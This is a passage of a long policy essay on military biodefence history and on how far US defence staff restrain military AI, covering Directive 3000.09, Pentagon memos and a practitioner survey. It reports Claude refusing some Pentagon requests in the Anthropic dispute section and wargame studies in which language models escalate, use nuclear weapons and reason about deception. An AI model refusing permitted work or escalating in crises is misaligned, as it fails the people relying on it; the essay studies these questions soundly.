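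Yeltsin banned the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed with Britain and America to exchange visits. The visits lapsed within a few years, and foreigners have never entered the main Russian military laboratories. The Pentagon says that Russia still has a weapons programme. The two defectors exposed the danger but didn't end it. Biopreparat's own work shrank drastically afterwards, although the collapse of the Soviet economy would have caused much of that decline anyway.

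Pasechnik and Alibek reduced the risk by breaking the rules that bound them and disclosing what they knew, but only after years of doing harm. Any argument for working inside defence institutions needs to account for this.

### Cleaning up afterwards

The programme that paid for cutting up Soviet missiles also dealt with the remains of the Soviet biological weapons effort. It dismantled Alibek's old plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. In 2002 a Pentagon team worked with Uzbekistan to neutralise anthrax that Soviet soldiers had buried on the Aral Sea test island. The United States and Europe also paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research, so that they had less reason to sell their skills.

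Over the following years, the work shifted to disease surveillance. The Pentagon paid for laboratories, freezers, locks and training in Georgia, Ukraine and other countries so that local scientists could identify outbreaks early and keep dangerous samples in fewer places. In Ukraine, it spent about $200 million from 2005 and supported 46 sites, most of them ordinary health and veterinary laboratories.

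Russia described these sites as secret American weapons laboratories and used the claim to help justify its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That November it asked the Security Council to investigate. Russia and China voted in favour, three members voted against and ten abstained. There was no good evidence for the accusation, but it was easier to make because the money came from a defence ministry. A civilian health agency could have bought the same freezers, but health agencies seldom had the money, while Congress would approve it in a defence budget.

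### Secret projects

American officials also ran secret projects that they would have found alarming if anyone else had run them. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed three, all meant to assess foreign threats. The CIA had built a replica of a Soviet germ bomb and tested it without live germs. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ production plant from commercial equipment to learn whether anyone would notice, and had made only harmless microbes in it. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine protected against it.

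The third project is perhaps the easiest to defend under the convention, which allows small amounts of a germ for protective purposes. The replica bomb is harder to defend because the convention also bans devices designed to deliver germs "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Supporters replied that nobody meant to use the replica in a war. Critics answered that a country can't be allowed to build germ bombs whenever it says it only wants to study them. American officials had disagreed among themselves about whether the replica was legal.

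The secrecy did more damage than the experiments. The United States had left the projects out of its yearly declarations. Six weeks before they became public, it had also rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention, partly arguing that inspections would expose biodefence secrets without catching cheats. If American intelligence had found Russia secretly doing the same three things, the United States would very probably have called them a weapons programme. Richard Spertzel, a retired Army biodefence officer, soon joined two arms control specialists in warning that new American plans for studying threats were close to what the convention prohibits.

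### The anthrax letters

Two weeks after the article appeared, somebody posted the first of several letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five.

The FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick. He was innocent, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators then turned to Bruce Ivins, a civilian microbiologist at the same institute who had spent two decades on anthrax vaccines and had helped the FBI examine the letters. He died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

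No court tested that conclusion. The FBI relied partly on genetic evidence linking the spores in the letters to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the laboratory work and found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The committee also found that science alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. It didn't review the other evidence, such as Ivins's late nights alone in the laboratory, and it reached no view on his guilt.

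The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the Army's biodefence programme, carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, the deadliest biological attacks in modern American history. Even if it was wrong about Ivins, the spores belonged to a strain that few places outside American biodefence research possessed.

The attack probably came from an insider, but the government responded by spending far more on biodefence, which greatly increased the number of insiders. By 2008, nearly 15,000 people had permission to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to a national commission on weapons of mass destruction. Most of them were civilians with good reasons to do that work.

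### Live anthrax by courier

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, used to send samples of killed anthrax to other laboratories so that they could develop detectors. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that its sample was alive. The Pentagon investigated and found that Dugway had been sending out live spores by mistake for more than a decade, to nearly 200 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. Of the 33 batches Dugway still had, 17 contained live anthrax.

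Nobody fell ill, though a couple of dozen people took antibiotics as a precaution. The military laboratories had no common standard for making sure samples were dead, and their final checks missed organisms that were still alive. An Army inquiry found failures by several leaders and staff, but no single person responsible for the incident.

Civilian laboratories have made similar mistakes. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax in much the same way. This suggests that such carelessness was not unique to the military, but Dugway kept shipping live samples for almost a year after that public warning.

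### Money for RNA vaccines

The best argument for military biodefence may be its early funding of RNA vaccines, which few companies wanted to pay for. Dan Wattendorf, an Air Force doctor working at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, wanted a vaccine that manufacturers could redesign within weeks of a new disease appearing. RNA vaccines carry instructions that the body uses to make a harmless piece of a virus, so manufacturers can target a new virus by changing the instructions. DARPA began funding such work around 2011, and in 2013 it promised up to $25 million to a young company called Moderna. In March 2020 the first volunteer received Moderna's COVID vaccine, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

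DARPA deserves only part of the credit for RNA vaccines. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman made the central discovery at the University of Pennsylvania in 2005, civilian agencies paid for much of the later work, and a German company, BioNTech, produced the other successful RNA vaccine. Even a small share of the credit, though, could represent many lives saved. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccines of all kinds prevented about 14.4 million deaths from COVID in their first year. If, for illustration, RNA vaccines prevented a third of those deaths and DARPA's early funding was responsible for 1% of that third, the funding would have saved about 48,000 lives, hundreds of times the official death tolls from Sverdlovsk and the letter attacks combined.

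Companies did most of this research and DARPA published a good deal about it, so a foreign government had little reason to fear it. DARPA's funding is unusual for biodefence, where protective drugs and vaccines have historically taken more than five years to reach soldiers, according to DVIDS's *Accelerating Medical Countermeasure Capabilities via Capability Portfolio Management (CPM) and Adaptive Acquisitions*.

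### The 2023 review and its successor

COVID also prompted the Department of Defense to review its own biodefence work. The *2023 Biodefense Posture Review* (2023), the first of its kind, concluded that the department had all the legal authority it needed but had spread the work across too many offices, had poor awareness of emerging threats and lacked shared research priorities. It treated natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks as one problem. It acknowledged that accidents could happen even in the best-equipped laboratories, and that adversaries could use the science behind life-saving medicines to develop new or enhanced agents.

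The review's main remedy was a Biodefense Council of senior officials. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, called it one of the most important reforms in a release from JPEO-CBRND, the office that buys protection against chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. A commentary in War on the Rocks criticised the review for using poorly defined terms and ignoring the medical and logistics offices that were already responsible for this work.

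By March 2026 officials were discussing an update, and an event that month laid the groundwork for a new review. Robert Kadlec, a retired Air Force doctor who is now the assistant secretary for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, spoke at the event, which launched a plan to deter biological attack (official account in Tune, 2026, *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*). In September the Atlantic Council was still asking the president to order a review, in *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*. On 12 October Army officials said that a Pentagon-wide "biodeterrent posture" was imminent (Vincent, 2026, *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats*).

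The change of name matters because the 2023 review was mostly about detecting outbreaks and coping with them, whereas Kadlec promised that anyone who used biological weapons would regret it. Deterrence may work against a government, but it does nothing about a natural outbreak or a leak, and a threat to retaliate is dangerous if officials mistake either one for an attack.

Civilian biodefence has meanwhile lost people and money. The Atlantic Council puts the number of White House staff working on biological security at up to 30 by the end of the Biden administration, and at times under President Trump nobody there has worked on it full-time. In September 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund civilian medical research, agreed to pay the Pentagon to develop medicines and tests for pandemic flu and other diseases. Mauroni (2026), in *USANCA’s Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*,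 puts the sum at $700 million, down from a reported $1.9 billion, and can't see why the NIH need the Pentagon for this. Foreign intelligence services probably can't see why either, and moving flu research under a defence ministry makes it harder for them to recognise legitimate work, with no obvious gain in safety.

### What defence bodies are doing with AI

The Federation of American Scientists warned in May 2026 that an AI system that helps a researcher analyse biological data may also make harmful experiments easier. Scientists have already used AI to design new viruses, though according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) these infect bacteria, not people.

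The US Army published a new biodefence strategy in September 2026. Dan Driscoll, who was Army secretary when he wrote its foreword, warned that AI and biotechnology were "dramatically lowering the barrier" to engineering biological weapons. The Army aims by 2035 to be able to fight during an outbreak or attack (Tucker, 2026, *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it*). Officers want AI to combine medical records, environmental sensors, supply data and intelligence to detect outbreaks early, with a person checking the results. Alison Tamasi, one of the officials behind the strategy, told Vincent that the strategy had no offensive side.

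Other defence bodies are working on diagnosis and on tracing attackers. A Pentagon research office wants to use AI to help develop a usable test from a sample of an unknown disease within hours instead of weeks (DVIDS's *The Shield and The Spear*). Kadlec's deterrence plan relies on AI to help identify whoever released a pathogen. None of this work requires creating a new pathogen, so it is among the safest kinds of biodefence. The obstacles are mundane; for example, a workshop held by the same research office found that its data came in too many formats to be of much use (*Data Science for Chemical and Biological Defense*, 2024).

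Much less is public about how the Pentagon plans to stop people misusing AI in biology, or what limits it sets on its own laboratories. In January 2025 someone asked HDIAC, an information centre that serves the Pentagon, the first of these questions. HDIAC finished its inquiry ten months later, and its public page, *What efforts has the U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) undertaken* (2025), includes the question but not the answer. There may be a good answer, but a foreign government would have to take that on trust.

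Some specialists think the threat is overblown. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) argues that nightmare scenarios have taken over American policy on unconventional weapons. An analysis by SecureBio and RAND, listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, gives this view some support. It found that chatbots often gave beginners wrong advice in a laboratory trial. But the trial used models from 2025, and beginners are the least worrying case. A trained microbiologist, like the one the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, needs much less help.

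### Weighing the two records

Military biodefence in America and Britain has prevented far more countable deaths than it has caused, largely through RNA vaccines. But catastrophic risk depends more on what could have happened. The Soviet programme prepared smallpox and plague for use in war, and a large release of either might have killed more people than DARPA's funding could ever have saved. Although this was a weapons programme and not biodefence, its staff included vaccine scientists, it used medical work as cover, and its leaders told people like Alibek that they were only keeping up with America. Biodefence therefore bears some of the blame for the Soviet programme, though nobody can say how much.

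What a defence scientist should do about it depends on which failure worries her, because a safeguard against one can be useless against another.

Staff vetting mainly protects against insiders. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists concluded in 2011 that Ivins's mental health history should have kept him away from anthrax, and that the Army could have found out about it if anyone had asked. But vetting is unreliable when dangerous people are so rare, and suspicion also fell on Hatfill. The risk also depends on how many people have access. If each of 15,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance of misusing a pathogen in a given year (an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one of them would do it would be 1.5% a year, or about 26% over 20 years. In theory, halving the number of people with access reduces the risk as much as vetting that catches half of the dangerous ones.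 Accurate inventories help too. When Fort Detrick counted its stock in 2009, it found more than 9,000 vials that weren't in its records, and the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Recent Rash of Biotechnology Risks* still recommended better inventory controls long afterwards.

Accidents require a different safeguard, since careful and loyal people have them too. The most convincing one is oversight by outsiders with legal power. Outsiders found the live anthrax from Dugway, and in July 2019 CDC inspectors decided that the Fort Detrick institute wasn't reliably sterilising its waste water and stopped its work on the most dangerous pathogens for months. An Army safety officer who reported the same fault would have had to persuade a commander with research deadlines. Openness about mistakes also helps if other laboratories read about them and check whether they are making the same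 ones, though Dugway shows that they may not.

Vetting staff does nothing to stop a secret weapons programme and helps to keep it hidden. Biopreparat vetted its staff thoroughly, and they kept quiet for 15 years. Inspection and openness work better, but only with governments willing to believe what they see. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to visit a Pentagon-funded laboratory in Tbilisi. Specialists from more than a dozen countries came and found nothing suspicious. Russia declined to attend and continued to make its accusations.

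Alibek had worked on biological weapons for years in the belief that the Americans were doing the same, but a visit to the United States changed his mind. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet team that toured American sites, including Fort Detrick. By his account, he found disused buildings and ordinary medical research, and no sign of a weapons programme. His superiors still wanted a report saying there was one. He resigned within weeks of getting home.

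## Whether defence staff have been able to restrain military uses of AI

Defence staff helped to write most of the American rules on military AI, and for about a decade those rules changed little from one administration to the next. Since 2025, political leaders who want the armed forces to adopt AI faster have put the rules under heavy pressure. How well each rule has held depends a good deal on its legal form, because a defence secretary can quickly cancel a memo but has no power to cancel a law.

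### What each rule requires

The most detailed duties are in Directive 3000.09, which Paul Scharre's working group drafted in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

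At the first review, a weapon's sponsors have to show that commanders can exercise judgement over the use of force. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, and stop or ask for instructions if it can't. At the second, they have to show that testing was realistic, operators are properly trained and lawyers have finished their review. The deputy defence secretary can waive everything except the legal review if there is an urgent military need.

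The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, keeping the wording about human judgement and requiring AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist from the University of Pennsylvania, was then running the policy office responsible for the directive, so someone who had built a career outside the Pentagon could influence the rule.

Defense Secretary Mark Esper had adopted those principles in February 2020, on the advice of a board of outsiders from technology companies and universities. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is the most concrete, because it requires that people be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

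| Rule | Duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Two senior reviews of most autonomous weapons, with realistic testing and a legal review | Pentagon officials, subject to the deputy secretary's waiver |
| Ethical principles (2020) | People must be able to understand, test and switch off AI systems | The offices that build or buy the AI |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | States should test military AI, review its legality and have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses | Nobody, since it isn't legally binding |
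| US-China statement (2024) | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody |
| Defence acts for 2024 and 2025 | The defence secretary must tell Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and report on approvals of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029 | The congressional defence committees |
| Nuclear policy statement in the 2025 defence act | AI should not weaken the principle that people carry out a president's nuclear orders | Congress, through hearings and budgets, but with no penalty |

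The State Department launched the Political Declaration in February 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. The first version called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The version other countries endorsed that November left this out.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not mention the warnings and advice a president would rely on. The American law passed the following month deals with carrying out the president's decision. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI making any launch or detonation decision, but left out a separate proposal to ban it from nuclear targeting.

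These measures mostly rule out letting a machine order a nuclear launch, which hardly anyone in Washington proposes, and do little to limit the use of AI in warning systems. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the Biden administration also promised to keep a human involved in "informing" the decision, but a new administration can replace that policy without congressional approval.

### The testers and the responsible AI staff

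A law protects the Pentagon's operational testing office by barring a major weapon from full production until the office's director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. The director can't forbid production, but Congress gets the report too.

Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut the testing office from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said the office duplicated work the services already did, and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The director must still report, because only Congress can abolish that duty, but now has far fewer staff to do the work. Career testers had no say in the cut. They can still decide how closely to examine the systems they review, though many AI tools cost too little to count as major weapons.

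The staff who explain the ethical principles to the rest of the Pentagon have even less protection. In 2021 the department issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed one official from each of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 military AI projects to find out how well the projects were following the tenets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

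Most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. But the division that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and not from a department instruction, which would be binding. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to clarify who oversees the work and to address the staff shortage.

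The ten officials were describing their own work, and they are too few to represent 300 projects. Still, several of them wanted more help from people who knew the guidelines, so the shortage probably had some effect. The seven empty posts may be a better opportunity for a cautious specialist than many more prestigious jobs, if the Pentagon ever advertises them.

### When speed became the policy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a department-wide AI strategy. It accepts that AI systems may not do quite what their users intend, because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy set up a board that can waive internal but not legal requirements, and gave officials 180 days to add a clause allowing "any lawful use" to AI contracts. A staff member who wants to delay a system now has to argue against the department's stated view that moving too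 slowly is the greater risk.

In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and keeping the existing framework. The staff rewriting the directive could have a great deal of influence, because even a slightly narrower definition of an autonomous weapon would exempt whole classes of weapons from senior review without abolishing the review.

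In April 2026 the US Joint Staff, which supports the Joint Chiefs, revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Joint Staff foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them at present. The Joint Staff also wrote that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It called for unambiguous ethical guidelines but did not include them in the doctrine.

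The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That may accurately describe current practice, but human monitoring is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries monitored by human crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three men aboard. The crews had very little time to question the system's output.

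The doctrine took several years to prepare, and a spokesperson said it drew on exercises and wargames, so career officers had plenty of opportunity to influence it. Defence staff don't always want more restraint than the politicians they answer to, so the officers may have pushed for the warning about ethics or written the sentence about full autonomy.

A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shows what it now costs an official to say no. It covers systems for shooting down drones, and ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the rules:

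- Anyone who rejects a commander's request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.
- Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of getting the information they need.
- One service can't repeat another's safety review unless a material change creates a new risk.
- If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's office.

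Soldiers under attack from drones have good reason to want quick answers, and these weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. A reviewer can still refuse a system if she has good evidence and is willing to put her name to the refusal, but she can no longer delay it just by being slow. If the Pentagon applied the same rules to AI for missile warning, ten days would be much too short for a lawyer, let alone an engineer, to find a rare fault.

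The Pentagon has also adopted at least one firm safeguard in this period. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, approved a software instruction that took effect on 8 September. It requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to software that affects safety or security, and requires developers to treat all AI-generated code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models they used. Unlike the 2021 tenets, these requirements are in a department instruction. The instruction is called "Accelerated Mission Software", which suggests that safeguards currently do better when officials present them as part of getting good software quickly.

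The next test will be the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone work under a four-star commander. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to start operating by 1 October 2027. The deadlines she lists cover guidance to the forces, career fields for robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not testing. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation sought for the project, the memo's fallback is for the defence secretary to delegate his existing powers.

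Congress may become less accommodating. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Adam Smith and Jack Reed, the likely chairs of the armed services committees, have both held the job before. Career staff can't set the committees' agenda, but a worrying report from a tester is more useful to a chairman who wants to read it.

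### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It refused to allow two uses of its Claude models, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models weren't reliable enough to pick and attack targets without a person involved. Hegseth wanted access for all lawful uses. In February 2026 the talks broke down, and he and President Trump declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers who might sabotage government systems.

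The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government under the first, which covers adversaries who might sabotage a system. She found that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising them, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

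The second law is broader and covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under that law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think a contractor's honest enforcement of its own restrictions was the kind of risk the law covers.

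The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but it doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. Judge Lin's decision remained in force, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, which is the question that matters most for safety.

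Career staff had little influence on the outcome. Under the second law, a department can exclude a supplier only after its heads of acquisition and information technology jointly recommend it, and in the Pentagon both are political appointees. Staff may have affected the evidence, because the court record describes Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence, and the people who made those requests presumably reported the refusals. If a tester had measured how often Claude picked the wrong target, the negotiators could have discussed that error rate, which would have been more useful than arguing about who was in charge.

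The dispute also made the wording of Directive 3000.09 more important. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. The contract language OpenAI published in February 2026 allows all lawful uses, and its limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says this means the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit. The next company may not get that promise, and if its contract follows whatever policy is in force, a change to the directive could also change the limits on its models.

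### A new task force and a line to Beijing

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials rather than a military unit. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The members named in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, but no uniformed personnel. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

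The announcement gave the armed forces no power to approve or stop an AI system. Michael has a seat, and Clayton oversees an intelligence community that includes several Pentagon agencies, so defence staff will probably supply facts and draft some of the text. They could use this work to explain how warning systems fail or what the testing office can no longer cover. They can't decide what the force recommends. Clayton has told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

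The US-China channel for AI incidents, announced a week and a half earlier, offers defence staff more practical work. Mid-level officers and diplomats have to decide what counts as an incident, who may report one, how quickly the other side should reply and what to say without giving away secrets. A clear procedure could keep one side from mistaking a runaway cyber tool for an attack. But the channel works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart, a decision no duty officer could have changed.

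### British and Chinese practice

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a mandatory rulebook for its staff, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, which gives a worried engineer a named person to go to. Project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the most serious ones upwards. However, the ministry enforces the rules itself, and critics still want stronger rules on testing.

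British ministers say they don't intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, and promised in 2022 to keep nuclear weapons under human political control. A House of Lords committee asked the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government declined. The Pentagon's definition has problems, but American officials can use it to determine which weapons need a review.

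Outsiders know much less about China. The government has not published anything like Directive 3000.09. It says it supports banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but a paper it submitted to the United Nations in 2022 defined these so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. One condition was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. China also declined to join the roughly 60 countries that endorsed a plan for military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a joint declaration, but China and the United States did not.

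Chinese officers seem to have doubts about military AI. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence specialists and found concerns about unreliable systems, poor data and unintended escalation. It isn't clear whether anyone in the chain of command acts on these concerns. Chinese procurement documents show steady interest in using AI to find American ships and satellites, according to research cited by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. They also cite an investigation by three news organisations into a proposed exchange of Russian combat data for Chinese AI.

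### What practitioners think

How well rules that rely on human judgement work depends on the people applying them. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey is one of the few sources on what American security practitioners think about these questions. The institute invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They answered more than 70 questions, mostly online, though 16 did so in an interview. The institute offered each respondent $150.

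The institute found its respondents through professional contacts and their recommendations, which helps explain why they aren't typical officials. Many aren't defence staff either. Of those who had worked in government, 47% had been at the Defense Department. The institute also gave everyone the answers in the same order, which can favour options near the top.

Respondents could choose which uses of AI they would forbid.

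| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI does not control nuclear command systems on its own | 89% |
| AI does not start military actions that could escalate between states | 70% |
| AI does not carry out cyber operations on its own | 67% |
| AI does not kill without human authorisation | 56% |
| AI is not used for mass surveillance | 52% |

The two limits at the bottom are close to the two that Anthropic insisted on. Only slight majorities supported them, even in a group that leans towards caution. The sample of 111 people was not random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points, so either limit might lack majority support among practitioners in general. That makes it less surprising that career staff did not visibly support Anthropic.

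Respondents' biggest military worry, ranked in the top three by 62%, was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can manage. About three-quarters rated testing as an effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe (the survey report gives both 74% and 79%). When asked to balance speed against safety, 38% wanted an even balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, but respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75%.

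Of only 56 respondents, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above their own limit, with 45% putting it in a higher range than their limit and 16% in the same range.

Of the 42 people who answered the nuclear questions, half thought the risks of adding AI to nuclear command and control outweighed the benefits, 21% took a positive view, and the rest were neutral or had mixed feelings. Almost nobody thought the government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems. Along with over-reliance, they worried most about mistaken or ambiguous warnings from AI, which 62% put in their top three. These fears are mostly about the part of the system that the Lima statement and the 2025 law don't cover.

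These answers show what people believe, not what they do at work. Respondents favoured caution in the same months that the Pentagon was removing barriers to speed, so having careful people is evidently not enough to restrain the Pentagon. Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner similarly complain in the foreword that the community has reached the right verdict but hasn't got its institutions to act on it.

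### Language models in wargames

Wargame experiments test judgement more directly, by giving language models the kind of crisis that officers train for. The early results are dated because the models are several generations old. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that no sensible ministry would have used, because it lacked the training that makes a model follow instructions safely.

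That experiment had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and the differences depended on the model and how the researchers set up the task.

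When the models had to simulate a discussion, the imaginary players agreed with each other far too easily. Telling a model that its players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what it did. Such a model could have badly misled a commander who used it to predict how a cautious or reckless opponent would behave. All three models are obsolete, but the method is still good, and a defence laboratory could repeat it with each new model.

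In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to surrender or give the other side what it wanted. The models reasoned skilfully about deception and reputation. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but escalated much more readily in games with one, which is worrying in a system meant for emergencies.

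Payne had no human players in the same games, so his 95% can't be compared with a human figure. The nearest comparison is Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), a study of declassified American wargames from the Cold War, many of them with senior officials and officers as players. Pauly found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the scenario pushed them towards it. But their scenarios were different from Payne's, and models may play a game less seriously than generals do. Companies have also replaced all three of Payne's models, and the newer ones would need to be tested to find out whether they are more or less violent.

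The experiments support keeping a person in charge, but a person who just accepts the machine's advice adds nothing. To test how readily people do this, Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, not officers. If officers are similar, a short introductory course on AI could leave them more inclined to over-rely on it than no course would.

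### What would show that inside staff changed an outcome

Directive 3000.09 is the best candidate so far for a lasting success by defence staff. It has been in force for 14 years under three presidents, and companies now write it into contracts. But the Pentagon doesn't publish its senior reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether the directive has stopped a dangerous weapon, improved one or only produced paperwork. There would be strong evidence that it works if a weapon failed its first review, came back with a better way of switching it off and later needed that feature. Congress requires reports until 2029 that list approvals, and its committees could also ask for refusals and for the changes that reviewers demanded before approving a weapon.

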